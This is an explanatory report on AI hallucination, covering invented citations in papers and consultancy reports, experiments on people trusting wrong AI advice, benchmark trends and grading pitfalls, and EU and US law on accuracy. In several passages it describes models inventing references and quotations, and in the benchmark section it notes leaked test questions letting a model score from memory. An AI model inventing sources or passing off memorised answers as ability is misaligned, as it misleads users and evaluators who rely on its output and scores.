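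In *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined 111 million references from three preprint archives and PubMed Central, a library of published biomedical papers. Some references have always been untraceable because of typing errors or gaps in the databases, so the researchers measured that share before ChatGPT and attributed any later excess to hallucination. By August 2025, the excess was 0.21% of references on bioRxiv (biology), 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv (mainly physics, mathematics and computer science) and 1.91% on SSRN (mainly social science and law). If the trend continued to the end of the year, these four collections gained about 147,000 invented references in 2025.

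The two studies' estimates for biomedical papers differ greatly. In Lin (2026), an interview with Topaz in Chinese, the audit's figure for early 2026 is 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers, or roughly one in 10,000 references, since the papers had about 50 each. Zhao and colleagues' estimate for the same library is 27 in 10,000 references. The audit's figure is probably too low, since an invented reference often has no identifier to check. Zhao and colleagues' figure could include real works missing from the databases, if these became more common after 2022. Both studies still found a steep rise.

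Zhao and colleagues also have evidence linking the rise to AI. Papers whose abstracts looked AI-written had more untraceable references, and so did fields with more of these papers. Most affected papers had only a few untraceable references among many real ones, as one would expect if authors accepted a model's suggestions without checking them all.

Some bad references don't come from a model. *GhostCite*, by Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), covers 56,381 papers from eight conferences and journals in AI and computer security. Software flagged 2,530 references, and 16 people spent about a month checking them by hand. They confirmed 739 as invalid, in 604 papers. The share of papers with an invalid reference was 1.61% in 2025, compared with an average of 0.89% for 2020 to 2024, a period that includes almost three years before ChatGPT's release.

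These audits have a better denominator than the court database because the number of papers examined is known, but it is not known how many of those papers were written with AI. If the share of papers with an invented reference rose tenfold while the share written with AI rose twentyfold, the rate per AI-written paper would have halved.

Newer models may have largely stopped inventing references. Owen Queen of Stanford and a colleague tested 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, using the original prompts for 50 well-known quirks of language models described in papers from late 2022 to 2025. The newest models almost never invented references, according to Gubailovsky's (2026) Russian-language article for TechInsider. By contrast, the 13 models tested for *GhostCite* invented between 14% and 95% of the references they supplied. Topaz told Lin that biomedical papers usually take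 100 to 200 days to go from submission to publication, so those published in early 2026 reflect the models of 2025. If Queen's result holds in everyday use, the share of papers with invented references should start to fall.

### How many invented references editors and reviewers catch

Publishing offers a rare chance to measure directly how often errors are caught, because the same manuscript passes through several checks. Zhao and colleagues obtained 30,981 manuscripts that arXiv's moderators had rejected. The rate of invented references was 4.5 times as high in these as in accepted manuscripts, but arXiv accepts far more manuscripts than it rejects, so about 79% of all invented references in submissions got through. The moderators are not entirely at fault, since nobody asks them to audit reference lists.

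Journals, which are supposed to be stricter, did no better at catching invented references. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with untraceable references into their published versions and found that 85% of the invented references were still there. Prestigious journals were also affected, and only the top tenth had a markedly lower rate.

The survey in *GhostCite* suggests that reference errors get through because many authors and reviewers don't check for them. Among the 94 researchers who gave valid responses, 41.5% of authors admitted to copying reference entries without checking them, and 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly. When Topaz's team audited published papers, 98.4% of the affected papers had been neither corrected nor retracted.

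Careful people miss errors too. Topaz, who studies AI in medicine, started the audit after using a chatbot to polish his own commentary. He knew that models hallucinate and checked every reference, but the chatbot had added a fake one during the revisions, and only a journal editor noticed it.

### Consultants' reports

In 2025, Deloitte agreed to repay the final instalment of a contract worth about A$440,000 to review the Australian government's system for automatically penalizing jobseekers who miss their obligations. Chris Rudge, a researcher at the University of Sydney, noticed that the published report cited academic works that did not exist. The report also contained an invented quotation from a court judgment. Deloitte issued a corrected version that disclosed the use of GPT-4o, and the department that commissioned the report said the recommendations had not changed.

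The report had passed checks at both Deloitte and the department, and an outsider caught the errors because he knew the field. Hale (2026), in *A major KPMG report on AI was found to be chock-full of hallucinations*, describes a similar case at another large consultancy. Two cases don't show how common such errors are. Consultancies write many reports that only the client reads, so outsiders cannot find the mistakes in them.

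### Experiments with wrong advice

In an experiment, researchers know which answers are wrong, so they can measure how often people accept them. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, asked 44 physicians in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases, with advice from GPT-4o that they were free to ignore. Half saw the model's ordinary advice, and the rest saw advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points.

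Since only half of the cases contained errors, the loss on those cases was probably about 28 points. That is a large effect, especially since all the physicians had completed 20 hours of AI training that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. But they did not follow the advice blindly, or their scores would probably have fallen much further.

An earlier, larger experiment found a similar effect in business. *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, 2023) studied 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, about half of whom worked on a case designed so that GPT-4 would tend to get it wrong. In that half, 84.5% of those without AI reached the right answer, compared with about 70% of those with GPT-4 and about 60% of those who had also received a short introduction to using it. The introduction may have made people more willing to rely on the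 model without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

The other consultants worked on 18 tasks that suited GPT-4. Those with AI finished 12% more tasks, worked 25% faster and produced better work. Relying on the model was therefore sensible for most of the tasks in the experiment, but the consultants could not easily tell whether a task suited the model.

Experience seems to protect people only partly from AI errors. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues showed 27 radiologists mammograms with ratings that supposedly came from AI. When the AI rating was right, inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time and very experienced ones 82%. When it was wrong, the figures were 20% and 46%. The study concerned image-reading software, and a chatbot's fluent written explanation could be either more persuasive or easier to see through.

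Each of the three experiments either included a high share of wrong answers or used a task chosen to mislead the AI. They therefore show how people respond to errors but not how often people encounter them. They also predate the current models, whose remaining errors may be harder to spot.

### Whether people check less as systems improve

It is reasonable to check a reliable source less often than an unreliable one, but people can relax too much. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua (2022) had 181 professional recruiters assess 44 résumés, some with the help of a better AI system and some with a worse one. Recruiters with the better system spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations more readily and judged the applicants less accurately than those with the worse system. The experiment predates ChatGPT, and a single study of résumé screening is weak evidence for a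 general rule.

Surveys of people who use chatbots at work suggest the same. Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, asked 319 workers about 936 tasks they had done with AI. Those with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, and those with more confidence in their own ability reported more. In *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a University of Melbourne and KPMG survey of over 48,000 people in 47 countries, about two thirds of employees who used AI at work said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. Both surveys rely on self-reports, and skipping the check may be harmless, such as when someone asks for team lunch ideas.

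If users check a model's answers less as it improves, the effect depends on how well they checked before. Suppose the model's error rate falls from 10% to 4%. If users previously caught half of the errors, 5% of answers were wrong and uncaught, and that share would fall to 4% even if they stopped checking altogether. But if they previously caught 90% of the errors, only 1% of answers were wrong and uncaught, and a drop in their catch rate to 60% would raise that share to 1.6%. Complacency is therefore most dangerous in fields with a tradition of careful checking, such as medicine and law, where a better model could leave patients and clients worse off.

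### Expressions of doubt and source links

A model could help users by signaling which answers to check. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, had 404 people answer medical questions, some with the help of an AI search engine that was sometimes wrong. When the AI expressed doubt in the first person ("I'm not sure, but..."), people agreed with it less often and got more questions right, though they still missed some errors. Impersonal doubt ("It's not clear, but...") had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

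Such warnings can help only if the model expresses doubt about the answers it gets wrong. The studies of chatbots' confidence above found that models are often too confident on hard questions, so many wrong answers would carry no warning. If a model expressed doubt about everything, people would soon ignore the warnings.

Links to sources also helped in a controlled experiment with 308 people. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) found that participants relied less on wrong answers when the answers came with sources or when the accompanying explanation contradicted itself. Explanations in general increased reliance on both correct and incorrect answers, so asking a chatbot to explain itself is a poor safeguard unless the user reads the explanation critically.

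In everyday browsing, people rarely open the links in AI search summaries. In *Google users are less likely to click on links when an AI summary appears in the results*, the Pew Research Center (2025) tracked the browsing of 900 American adults, who clicked a link in the summary on just 1% of their visits to pages with a summary. Most searches are probably too trivial to check, and someone researching a drug dose may click more often. But when so few people open the links, they will usually miss cases where the cited source is real but does not support the answer.

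If a disclosure duty required only a general warning, a company could comply by adding an impersonal phrase to every answer, which would probably change very little. A duty to flag the answers that the model is likely to get wrong has better experimental support, but a regulator would have to test whether the flags appear on the right answers.

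## Whether the results form a single trend

Hallucination rates have fallen on most tests of factual questions and in OpenAI's samples of everyday conversations, but not clearly on tests of summaries or in the repeated study of invented software packages. None of the tests above measured the leading models from 2023 to 2026 with the same questions and grader, so the common claim that rates have fallen since 2023 is based on shorter comparisons.

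### Comparisons on the same test

The table lists the closest available approximations to a like-for-like comparison. The dates are the models' release dates.

| Test and what it counts | Dates | Models | First → last value | What stayed the same | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA without search, wrong answers | April–August 2025 | o4-mini → gpt-5-thinking-mini | 75% → 26% | Questions | Better |
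| AA-Omniscience, wrong answers | August–November 2025 | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 49% → under 39% | Questions, instruction, grader | Better |
| HalluHard without search, failed claims and code | August–December 2025 | GPT-5 → GPT-5.2 | 72% → 59% | Opening questions, judge | Better |
| OpenAI's everyday prompts (August card), responses with a major error | April–August 2025 | o3 → GPT-5 Thinking | 22.0% → 4.8% | Prompts, grader, search | Better |
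| OpenAI's everyday prompts (December card), responses with a major error | August–December 2025 | GPT-5 Thinking → GPT-5.2 Thinking | 7.3% → 5.8% | Prompts, grader, search | Better |
| FACTS Search, questions not answered correctly | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | about 36% → 16% | Questions, grader | Better |
| FACTS Grounding, failed responses | 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro → Gemini 3 Pro | 26% → 31% | Documents, judges | Worse |
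| FACTS Grounding, failed responses | August–November 2025 | GPT-5 → GPT-5.1 | 30% → 50% | Documents, judges | Worse |
| Vectara's short articles, unfaithful summaries | 2023–2025 | GPT-4 → GPT-5 (high) | 1.8% → 1.4% | Articles, detector | No clear change |
| Invented software packages, share of mentions | 2024–2026 | Average commercial model | 5.2% → 4.4% | Prompts, but not counting rules | No clear change |

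All six improvements are between models released in 2025, and five involve OpenAI's models. The two comparisons that start earlier show no clear change, and the apparent drop in invented packages seems to come from better checking of package names. Both comparisons may understate progress, because GPT-4 already made so few errors on Vectara's short articles that its successors had little room to improve, and Churilov did not test the strongest models of spring 2026 on packages.

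A comparison between different versions of a test can still be informative if the change puts the newer model at a disadvantage. Claude Fable 5.2 gave fewer wrong answers on AA-Omniscience than Claude 4.1 Opus even though the questions had become harder, which is probably the best evidence that progress continued into 2026. OpenAI's percentage reductions for 2026 are weaker evidence, because OpenAI tested on conversations that users had flagged, which favors the newer model.

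### Knowledge, abstention and search

A model can give fewer wrong answers because it knows more, or because it abstains more often when it doesn't know. The wrong-answer share is the product of two numbers, so the two causes can be separated:

wrong-answer share = (1 − accuracy) × conditional hallucination rate

| Model and test | Not answered correctly | Conditional rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
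| o4-mini, SimpleQA | 76% | 99% | 75% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini, SimpleQA | 78% | 33% | 26% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus, AA-Omniscience | 64% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, AA-Omniscience v1.1 | 21% | 57% | 12% |

The share of wrong answers fell by 60% to 65% in both pairs, but the drop came from more abstentions in OpenAI's newer model and from more correct answers in Anthropic's. GPT-5.1's gain on AA-Omniscience also came from abstention, since Jackson and colleagues found no model that exceeded the 39% accuracy GPT-5 had already reached.

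The difference matters to a regulator because a developer can undo a gain in abstention with one update. The chatbots in NewsGuard's audits went from declining 31% of prompts to declining none in a year. Gains in knowledge are harder to lose, unless the developer moves users to a smaller model. More reasoning doesn't reliably make models more cautious. Fan and colleagues found that when models reasoned before answering short questions, GPT-5.2 abstained more and DeepSeek's models abstained less.

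To measure knowledge alone, a tester has to stop models from abstaining. Since August 2026, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, has told models that the test is "a guessing game" and asked for their single best guess, according to its *SimpleQA Verified*. Without this instruction, Claude Haiku 4.5 declined 82% of the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined 64%, while Gemini 3.1 Pro declined only 2%. Haiku therefore couldn't have scored more than 18%, however much it knew. With the instruction, the models that Epoch AI retested declined under 1% of questions on average, down from 15%.

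Epoch AI gives 94% as the best score on this test, compared with 74% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February 2026. The best models clearly have much more knowledge than a year ago. But the test's instructions require models to guess, so its scores can't show whether models have become better at declining to answer when they lack the knowledge.

Results on tasks with search and documents show a third pattern. Google DeepMind (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 35% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on closed-book questions and 55% lower on questions with search. The newer model failed more often on FACTS Grounding, which tests answers based on supplied documents. A hospital that upgraded to summarize patient records might therefore have ended up with less faithful summaries, even though the new model answered factual questions more accurately.

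Search also shrinks the differences between models. Hacks/Hackers' *Google's New Benchmark Reveals Wide Gaps in AI Factual Accuracy* reports that Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on the closed-book questions, GPT-5 56% and Claude 4.5 Opus 31%. With search, they scored 84%, 78% and 73%. The two parts of the test use different questions, so the gains are approximate, but the gap between first and last fell from 46 points to 11. A trend in closed-book scores is therefore a poor guide to the accuracy of products that use search.

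### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader flags 80% of false answers (its sensitivity) and passes 97% of correct ones (its specificity). If 26 of 1,000 answers are false, the grader flags about 21 of them, but it also flags about 29 of the 974 correct answers. The measured hallucination rate is then 5%, almost twice the true rate of 2.6%.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend a standard correction from epidemiology:

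true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

For a measured rate of 5%, this gives a true rate of (0.05 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.80 + 0.97 − 1) = 0.02/0.77, or about 2.6%. If the measured rate then falls to 3.5%, the true rate falls to about 0.6%. The published figures would show a 30% drop when the true rate had fallen by 75%.

The correction works only if the specificity is known very precisely. The next table keeps sensitivity at 80%.

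| Assumed specificity | True rate when 5% is measured | True rate when 3.5% is measured | True fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 5.1% | 3.2% | 38% |
| 98% | 3.8% | 1.9% | 50% |
| 97% | 2.6% | 0.6% | 75% |
| 96% | 1.3% | Below zero | Can't be calculated |

The table also assumes that the grader judges both models' answers equally well. If the grader's specificity is 97% for the older model and 98.5% for the newer one, perhaps because the newer model writes more clearly, the true rates are 2.6% and 2.5%, which leaves almost no improvement.

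Differences between models can be much larger than that. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had the model Mistral Large grade two small models' answers to exam-style questions. He measured grading quality by the formula's denominator, which is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that guesses. In biology, it was 0.09 for one model's answers and 0.38 for the other's, and applying one correction to both models produced a confident result in the wrong direction. Dividing by a small number magnifies any mistake in the assumed error rates, so a corrected comparison can be worse than one based on the raw figures.

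Most testers also have too few human labels to estimate specificity well. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) gives an unusually well-documented example from a different task, in which GPT-5.4 judged whether two comments on a scientific paper made the same point. It correctly identified 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones, for a specificity of 96.8%. But with only 94 dissimilar pairs, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 91% to 99%. If a hallucination grader had the same record, a measured rate of 5% could mean a true rate anywhere from zero to about 4.5%.

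People would have to check about 4,500 sound answers to estimate a judge's specificity of 97% to within half a percentage point. Fan and colleagues checked HalluHard's judge on about 120 claims. They report hallucination rates far above 5%, so the imprecision matters less for their results than for OpenAI's claim-level rates, which are around 1%.

Hallucinations are getting harder to label as tests move to longer documents. In *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026) note that people have difficulty labeling errors in long documents, which is partly why few benchmarks include them. They also found that mistakes in the labels made detectors perform worse.

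### Answer keys, leaked questions and changing tests

Wrong reference answers limit how high an accurate model can score. About 3% of SimpleQA's reference answers are wrong, so a model that halved its true error rate on the other questions, from 2% to 1%, would lower its measured rate only from about 4.9% to 4.0%, and its progress would seem to be slowing. A model that scored well above 97% would have to reproduce mistakes in the answer key, which would suggest that it had seen the key.

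Test questions leak into training data when developers collect text from the web. A model can then answer from memory, which makes newer models look better than they are. Epoch AI suspects that this happened with Qwen3-Max-Instruct, a Chinese model, on SimpleQA Verified. Leaked public prompts may also have hidden a small increase in the rate at which models invent software packages. Churilov did not run new prompts, which could have settled this.

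The way testers choose questions can exaggerate progress too. The original SimpleQA questions were chosen to be difficult for GPT-4, so comparing GPT-4 with a later model favors the later one. Google's researchers then filtered the questions for SimpleQA Verified, partly to keep those that were hard for GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They didn't use Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro for filtering, which makes the rise in accuracy between those two models, from 54.5% to 72.1%, more trustworthy.

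Measured hallucination rates jump upward when testers replace easy questions with hard ones. The AA-Omniscience, Vectara and OpenAI tests have all changed in this way, so a chart that joined the old figures to the new ones could show hallucination getting worse even as models improved.

### Settings, selective reporting and language

A model's hallucination rate can vary with its settings. On HalluHard's legal questions, GPT-5.2's rate ranges from 26% to 46% depending on its reasoning effort. That 20-point range is wider than the 13-point improvement from GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 in the table, so a company could make a new model look better by testing it at high reasoning effort and the old one at low. Results with search are also incomplete. Fan and colleagues could not test Gemini with search because their judge could not open the links Gemini returned, and they did not test any open-weight model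 with search.

Outsiders can't always be sure which model they are testing. Churilov requested DeepSeek V3.2 through a general name that DeepSeek can point to any version. During the same period, the company's system returned the label V4 Flash, so part of the test may have run on that model instead.

Developers also choose which results to publish. Suppose a company runs ten separate tests on a new model that is no more accurate than the old one. If each test has a 5% chance of showing an impressive drop in errors by luck, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. The company could then truthfully announce that result. Announcements can also be selective without hiding anything. Google DeepMind's announcement highlighted the two parts of FACTS on which Gemini 3 Pro had cut errors, though readers could find the decline on documents by comparing scores on the leaderboard.

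Data on languages other than English are too sparse to show a trend. AA-Omniscience uses only English questions. The European Broadcasting Union's study covered 14 languages, but journalists collected the answers in a single round over a few weeks in 2025, so it can't show change over time. The audit of regional BBC stories found worse results in Hindi, so improvements in English may not carry over to other languages.

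### The best model and the models people use

Leaderboards draw attention to the best model, but many people use a cheaper or older one. In OpenAI's August 2025 figures, the share of everyday responses with a major error fell by 78% between o3 and GPT-5 Thinking. Most questions went to the company's faster models, whose rate fell from 20.6% to 11.6%. If the faster models handled 90% of questions before and after GPT-5's launch, the average rate fell from 20.7% to 10.9%. That is a 47% drop, which is still large but much smaller than 78%.

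The difference between large and small models can exceed the improvement from one generation to the next. On HalluHard, Claude Haiku 4.5 hallucinated at an average rate of 80% and Claude Opus 4.5 at 60%. Small models don't always do worse, since Haiku invented fewer packages than the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6. But Churilov warns that smaller open models and older versions of Llama, which many companies still run, may invent packages at rates like those of 2024.

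A product can also fall behind without changing. When Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro in February 2026, it ranked second of the 162 models that Epoch AI tracked. Later that year, it ranked 42nd of 248. If a company built a customer service bot on it in February and left it alone, customers would still see the same error rate as in February.

The average error rate across all answers can rise even if every model improves. Suppose the error rate of a strong model falls from 4% to 3% and that of a cheap model falls from 12% to 10%. If the cheap model's share of all answers rises from 50% to 90%, perhaps because a search engine starts showing its answers to everyone, the average error rate rises from 8% to 9.3%. Measuring the trend in the public's exposure to false answers therefore requires weighting each model by the number of answers it gives, which developers know but rarely publish.

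### What a measure fit for policy would need

Governments can't safely rely on any current test to track hallucination. Independent testers run AA-Omniscience and keep most of its questions secret, but it doesn't reflect ordinary use. OpenAI's everyday prompts did, but the company chose them, ran the grader and decided when to stop publishing results.

Testers should keep a core set of secret questions the same for years, with new questions alongside it to replace those that leak or become too easy. They should run the same models on both sets to link the results. Suppose a model fails 2% of the old questions and 20% of the new ones, and its successor fails 8% of the new ones. The successor's rate on the old scale would be about 0.8% (2% × 8/20).

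This link is valid only if the change of questions affects all models similarly, and sometimes it doesn't. When Vectara introduced its longer articles, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite's rate rose by about a seventh and GPT-5's at least doubled. Testers should therefore run many models on both sets of questions. Artificial Analysis had results for 86 models when it launched version 1.1, and it plots their scores against the models' release dates, so it doesn't need to link versions. Testers should also keep every answer so that when a grader is retired or improved, they can regrade the old answers instead of starting a new series.

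Independent auditors need the same version of the product that the public uses, with the same search tools and default settings, and notice before the developer changes it. They should also publish their rules before they see the results. Churilov did this for the fourth version of his package study, and he listed every number that had changed from earlier versions and why. Without that list, readers could easily have mistaken the lower rates for an improvement in the models.

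Auditors can't learn what people ask from test questions, so they need a random sample of real conversations, with personal details removed, from each major product and language. They would need about 6,700 responses from each model, even with a perfect grader, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 5% to 4% in the share of responses with an error. People would also have to check several thousand of the grader's verdicts.

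Suppose a product makes 100 errors a day, 98 trivial and two dangerous. After an update, it makes 46 trivial errors and four dangerous ones. Its hallucination rate has halved, but users face twice as many dangerous errors. The physicians who compared discharge summaries in San Francisco rated the potential harm of each error from 0 to 7, and auditors could use a similar scale for medical, legal and financial answers. Experts would need to do at least some of the rating, because laypeople may not recognize that an error such as a wrong dose is dangerous.

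## What the law already requires about accuracy

Neither the European Union nor the United States has set a maximum hallucination rate for chatbots. Many laws still apply to false output because they forbid misleading advertising, protect reputations or hold professionals responsible for the documents they sign. Few of these laws depend on a measured error rate, and most of those let the seller choose the measure.

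### High-risk systems in the European Union

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, includes a duty of accuracy for "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires these systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy", for which it gives no number, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. The seller must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics behind it in the instructions for use.

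The Act classifies a system as high-risk based on its use, however often it makes mistakes. One list in the Act covers uses such as hiring, grading exams and deciding who gets welfare benefits. Another covers AI in products that already have their own safety laws, such as medical devices. A research tool that helps judges interpret the law is on the first list, but the same tool sold to law firms isn't, and neither is an ordinary chatbot, even one that gets many facts wrong.

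Recital 74 of the EU AI Act, an explanatory passage, links the appropriate level of accuracy to a system's purpose and the state of the art. The required level could therefore rise as models improve. For example, a product that puts an unsupported statement in 12% of its summaries of patient records might be acceptable when the best tools do so in 10%, but might not be once the best tools get down to 2%.

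The duty to declare accuracy is more concrete, but Article 15 doesn't specify which metric to use. A seller could declare the accuracy, the wrong-answer share or the conditional hallucination rate, which can differ widely for the same answers. Buyers could not compare two products unless both sellers used the same metric and the same kind of questions. The Commission must encourage common benchmarks under the same article, which would make comparison easier.

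No company has to comply with Article 15 yet. It was due to apply to the listed uses from August 2, 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products. The EU's reasons included delays in writing technical standards and setting up national supervision.

Many products will be exempt from the duty for longer. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that systems already on the market when the rules start are covered only if someone substantially modifies them later. Systems for public authorities must comply by August 2030 whether or not they are modified. A private employer that buys a hiring tool in 2027 could therefore use it for years without Article 15 applying. Developers often replace the language model inside a product, so much will depend on whether that counts as a substantial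 modification.

### Europe's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT and Claude. Developers of the most advanced ones must assess and reduce "systemic risks", which are roughly harms on a large scale. This duty covers models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET (2025), a research center at Georgetown University. It has applied since August 2025.

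A voluntary code of practice describes one way to comply. The code's safety chapter, published by the European Commission (2025), lists a model's tendency to "hallucinate" and a lack of reliability as possible sources of systemic risk. But hallucination is not among the four risks that developers must always assess, which are chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

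A developer following the code would ask whether hallucination could contribute to a large-scale harm, such as a popular chatbot giving dangerous advice during an epidemic. It would then estimate the likelihood and severity of that harm and compare them with a limit it had set in advance. An error rate could be part of this calculation. But CSET notes that developers choose their own limits and have to publish only summaries of their assessments, and only in some circumstances. The public might therefore never see the error rate.

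The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand information and access to a model, order a developer to reduce a risk, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). It can also have a model withdrawn from the market. But the Commission's AI Office calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice" (European Commission, *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*, 2026), so a fine for hallucination alone seems unlikely.

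The Act also requires developers of some AI systems to tell users that they are interacting with AI and to mark text as AI-generated. Developers of systems that were on the market before August 2026 had until December 2 to add the marks. Readers still have to check whether marked text is true.

### False statements about people

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, requires companies to keep personal data accurate and to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate data. This duty applies to each statement about an identifiable person. A company whose chatbot is right about 99.9% of people could still break the law if the chatbot falsely says that one of the others committed a crime. The GDPR doesn't cover false statements about drugs or court rulings unless they concern an identifiable person.

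The Vienna-based privacy group noyb has filed two complaints against OpenAI on this ground. The first, from April 2024, concerned a public figure whose date of birth ChatGPT got wrong. noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC* records that the Austrian regulator decided it did not have sole jurisdiction, and that the complaint had reached the Irish regulator's complaint-handling unit by January 2025. The complaint was still pending about 19 months after it was filed.

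The second complaint, filed in Norway in March 2025, is about a far more serious falsehood. ChatGPT had said that a man murdered two of his children and tried to kill the third. noyb wants the regulator to make OpenAI delete the statement and adjust the model so that it stops producing inaccurate results. By June 2025 the Irish regulator was handling this case too, and it had not reached a decision by November 2026.

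Neither complaint would be easy to remedy. A company can correct a birthday in a customer database by changing one entry, but a language model has no such entry. OpenAI could filter the false statement out of ChatGPT's answers, but that would hide the error without removing its source in the model's parameters. Having the model search the web or decline to answer more often would reduce such errors without eliminating them. A regulator would have to decide which of these measures counts as a reasonable step, and test results could inform that decision. If a cheap safeguard cut the rate of false statements about people from 5% to 0.5%, a company that left it out would have a weak defense.

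The best-known European penalty against OpenAI was a €15 million fine that Italy's regulator imposed in November 2024. It concerned matters such as the legal basis for training the company's models, age checks and a data breach, not accuracy. The Court of Rome annulled the fine on March 18, 2026. ADVANT Nctm's *Why did the Court of Rome annul the Data Protection Authority’s order* (2026) explains that the court considered only jurisdiction. The Irish regulator had recognized OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its European base in February 2024, so Italy should have handed over the case.

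The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement action of its kind. The accuracy principle is therefore strict as written but has hardly been tested against chatbots, and the first real answer on how it applies to them will probably come from Ireland.

### The hallucination rate that Texas challenged

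Pieces Technologies, a company in Dallas, sells software that summarizes hospital patients' conditions and treatment. It advertised a "severe hallucination rate" below 0.001%, or one in 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were giving the company live patient data. The Texas attorney general investigated the advertised rate under the state's law against deceptive trade practices and announced a settlement in September 2024 (*Attorney General Ken Paxton Reaches Settlement in First-of-its-Kind Healthcare Generative AI Investigation*).

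Under the settlement described in WilmerHale's *Texas Attorney General's Office Reaches Settlement with AI Company Over Deceptive Claims* (2024), whenever Pieces advertises a metric for its AI's output, it must either explain what the metric means and how it calculated it, or hire an independent auditor whose findings support the claim. It must also tell customers about the product's known limitations and how misuse could harm patients. These duties run through 2029, according to Rangel's *Novel Settlement Reached in Generative AI Deceptive Trade Practices Healthcare Investigation* (2024).

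The settlement sets no maximum hallucination rate. Pieces could advertise a rate of 5% if that was the true figure and the company explained how it was calculated, but it could not advertise 0.001% without a sound basis, even if its software was the best on the market.

Pieces paid no penalty and denied wrongdoing. The investigators concluded that the company's figures were "likely inaccurate", but no court ruled on them, and the state did not publish a rate of its own. The company defended its rate and pointed out that the industry has no common system for classifying the severity of hallucinations in hospital summaries, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Texas Attorney General Resolves Investigation of GenAI Healthcare Technology Firm*.

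Pieces had a point, because counting only "severe" hallucinations can greatly lower a rate. In the study by Williams and colleagues, reviewers found 23 hallucinations in GPT-4 Turbo's discharge summaries, and at most one could have caused permanent harm or worse. The unit also matters, because if "one in 100,000" counts statements and a summary contains 20 of them, as many as one in 5,000 summaries could contain a severe hallucination.

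A rate that low is also very hard to prove. Even if reviewers found no severe hallucinations, they would need to check about 300,000 randomly chosen outputs to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one in 100,000. At five minutes each, that would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years for one full-time physician. A regulator who doesn't know the true rate can therefore still challenge such a claim by asking how many outputs the company checked.

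### Accuracy claims and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, applies the same principle nationally. It alleged that Workado advertised its tool for detecting AI-written text as 98% accurate, although an independent test found 53% accuracy on general text, close to the 50% expected from a coin toss. The FTC's final order of August 2025 bars Workado from making such claims without reliable evidence.

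DoNotPay called its chatbot "the world's first robot lawyer", a claim that included no number. The FTC alleged that the company had never tested whether the chatbot worked as well as a human lawyer. DoNotPay agreed to pay $193,000 and to warn past subscribers about the product's limits, under an order that became final in early 2025. A seller who compares its product with a professional therefore also needs evidence of how well the professional performs, and tests that compare the two are rare and hard to conduct fairly.

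The FTC has been less willing to treat false output as unlawful in itself. In 2024 it issued an order against Rytr, whose writing tool could produce customer reviews full of details the user had never supplied. In December 2025, under new leadership, it set the order aside. The companies most exposed to FTC action are therefore those that advertise a level of reliability, and a company can reduce its exposure by making no such claims.

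### Medical devices and government purchases

Under US law, software is generally a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosis or treatment. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some devices before sale and asks for evidence that they are safe and effective in their intended use. An error rate can be central to that evidence, but the acceptable rate depends on the device. A false statement in an appointment reminder matters less than one in a cancer diagnosis.

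The agency has discussed hallucination with outside advisers since 2024. When the advisers met in November 2025 to consider chatbots for mental health, the agency had not authorized any device of that kind based on generative AI.

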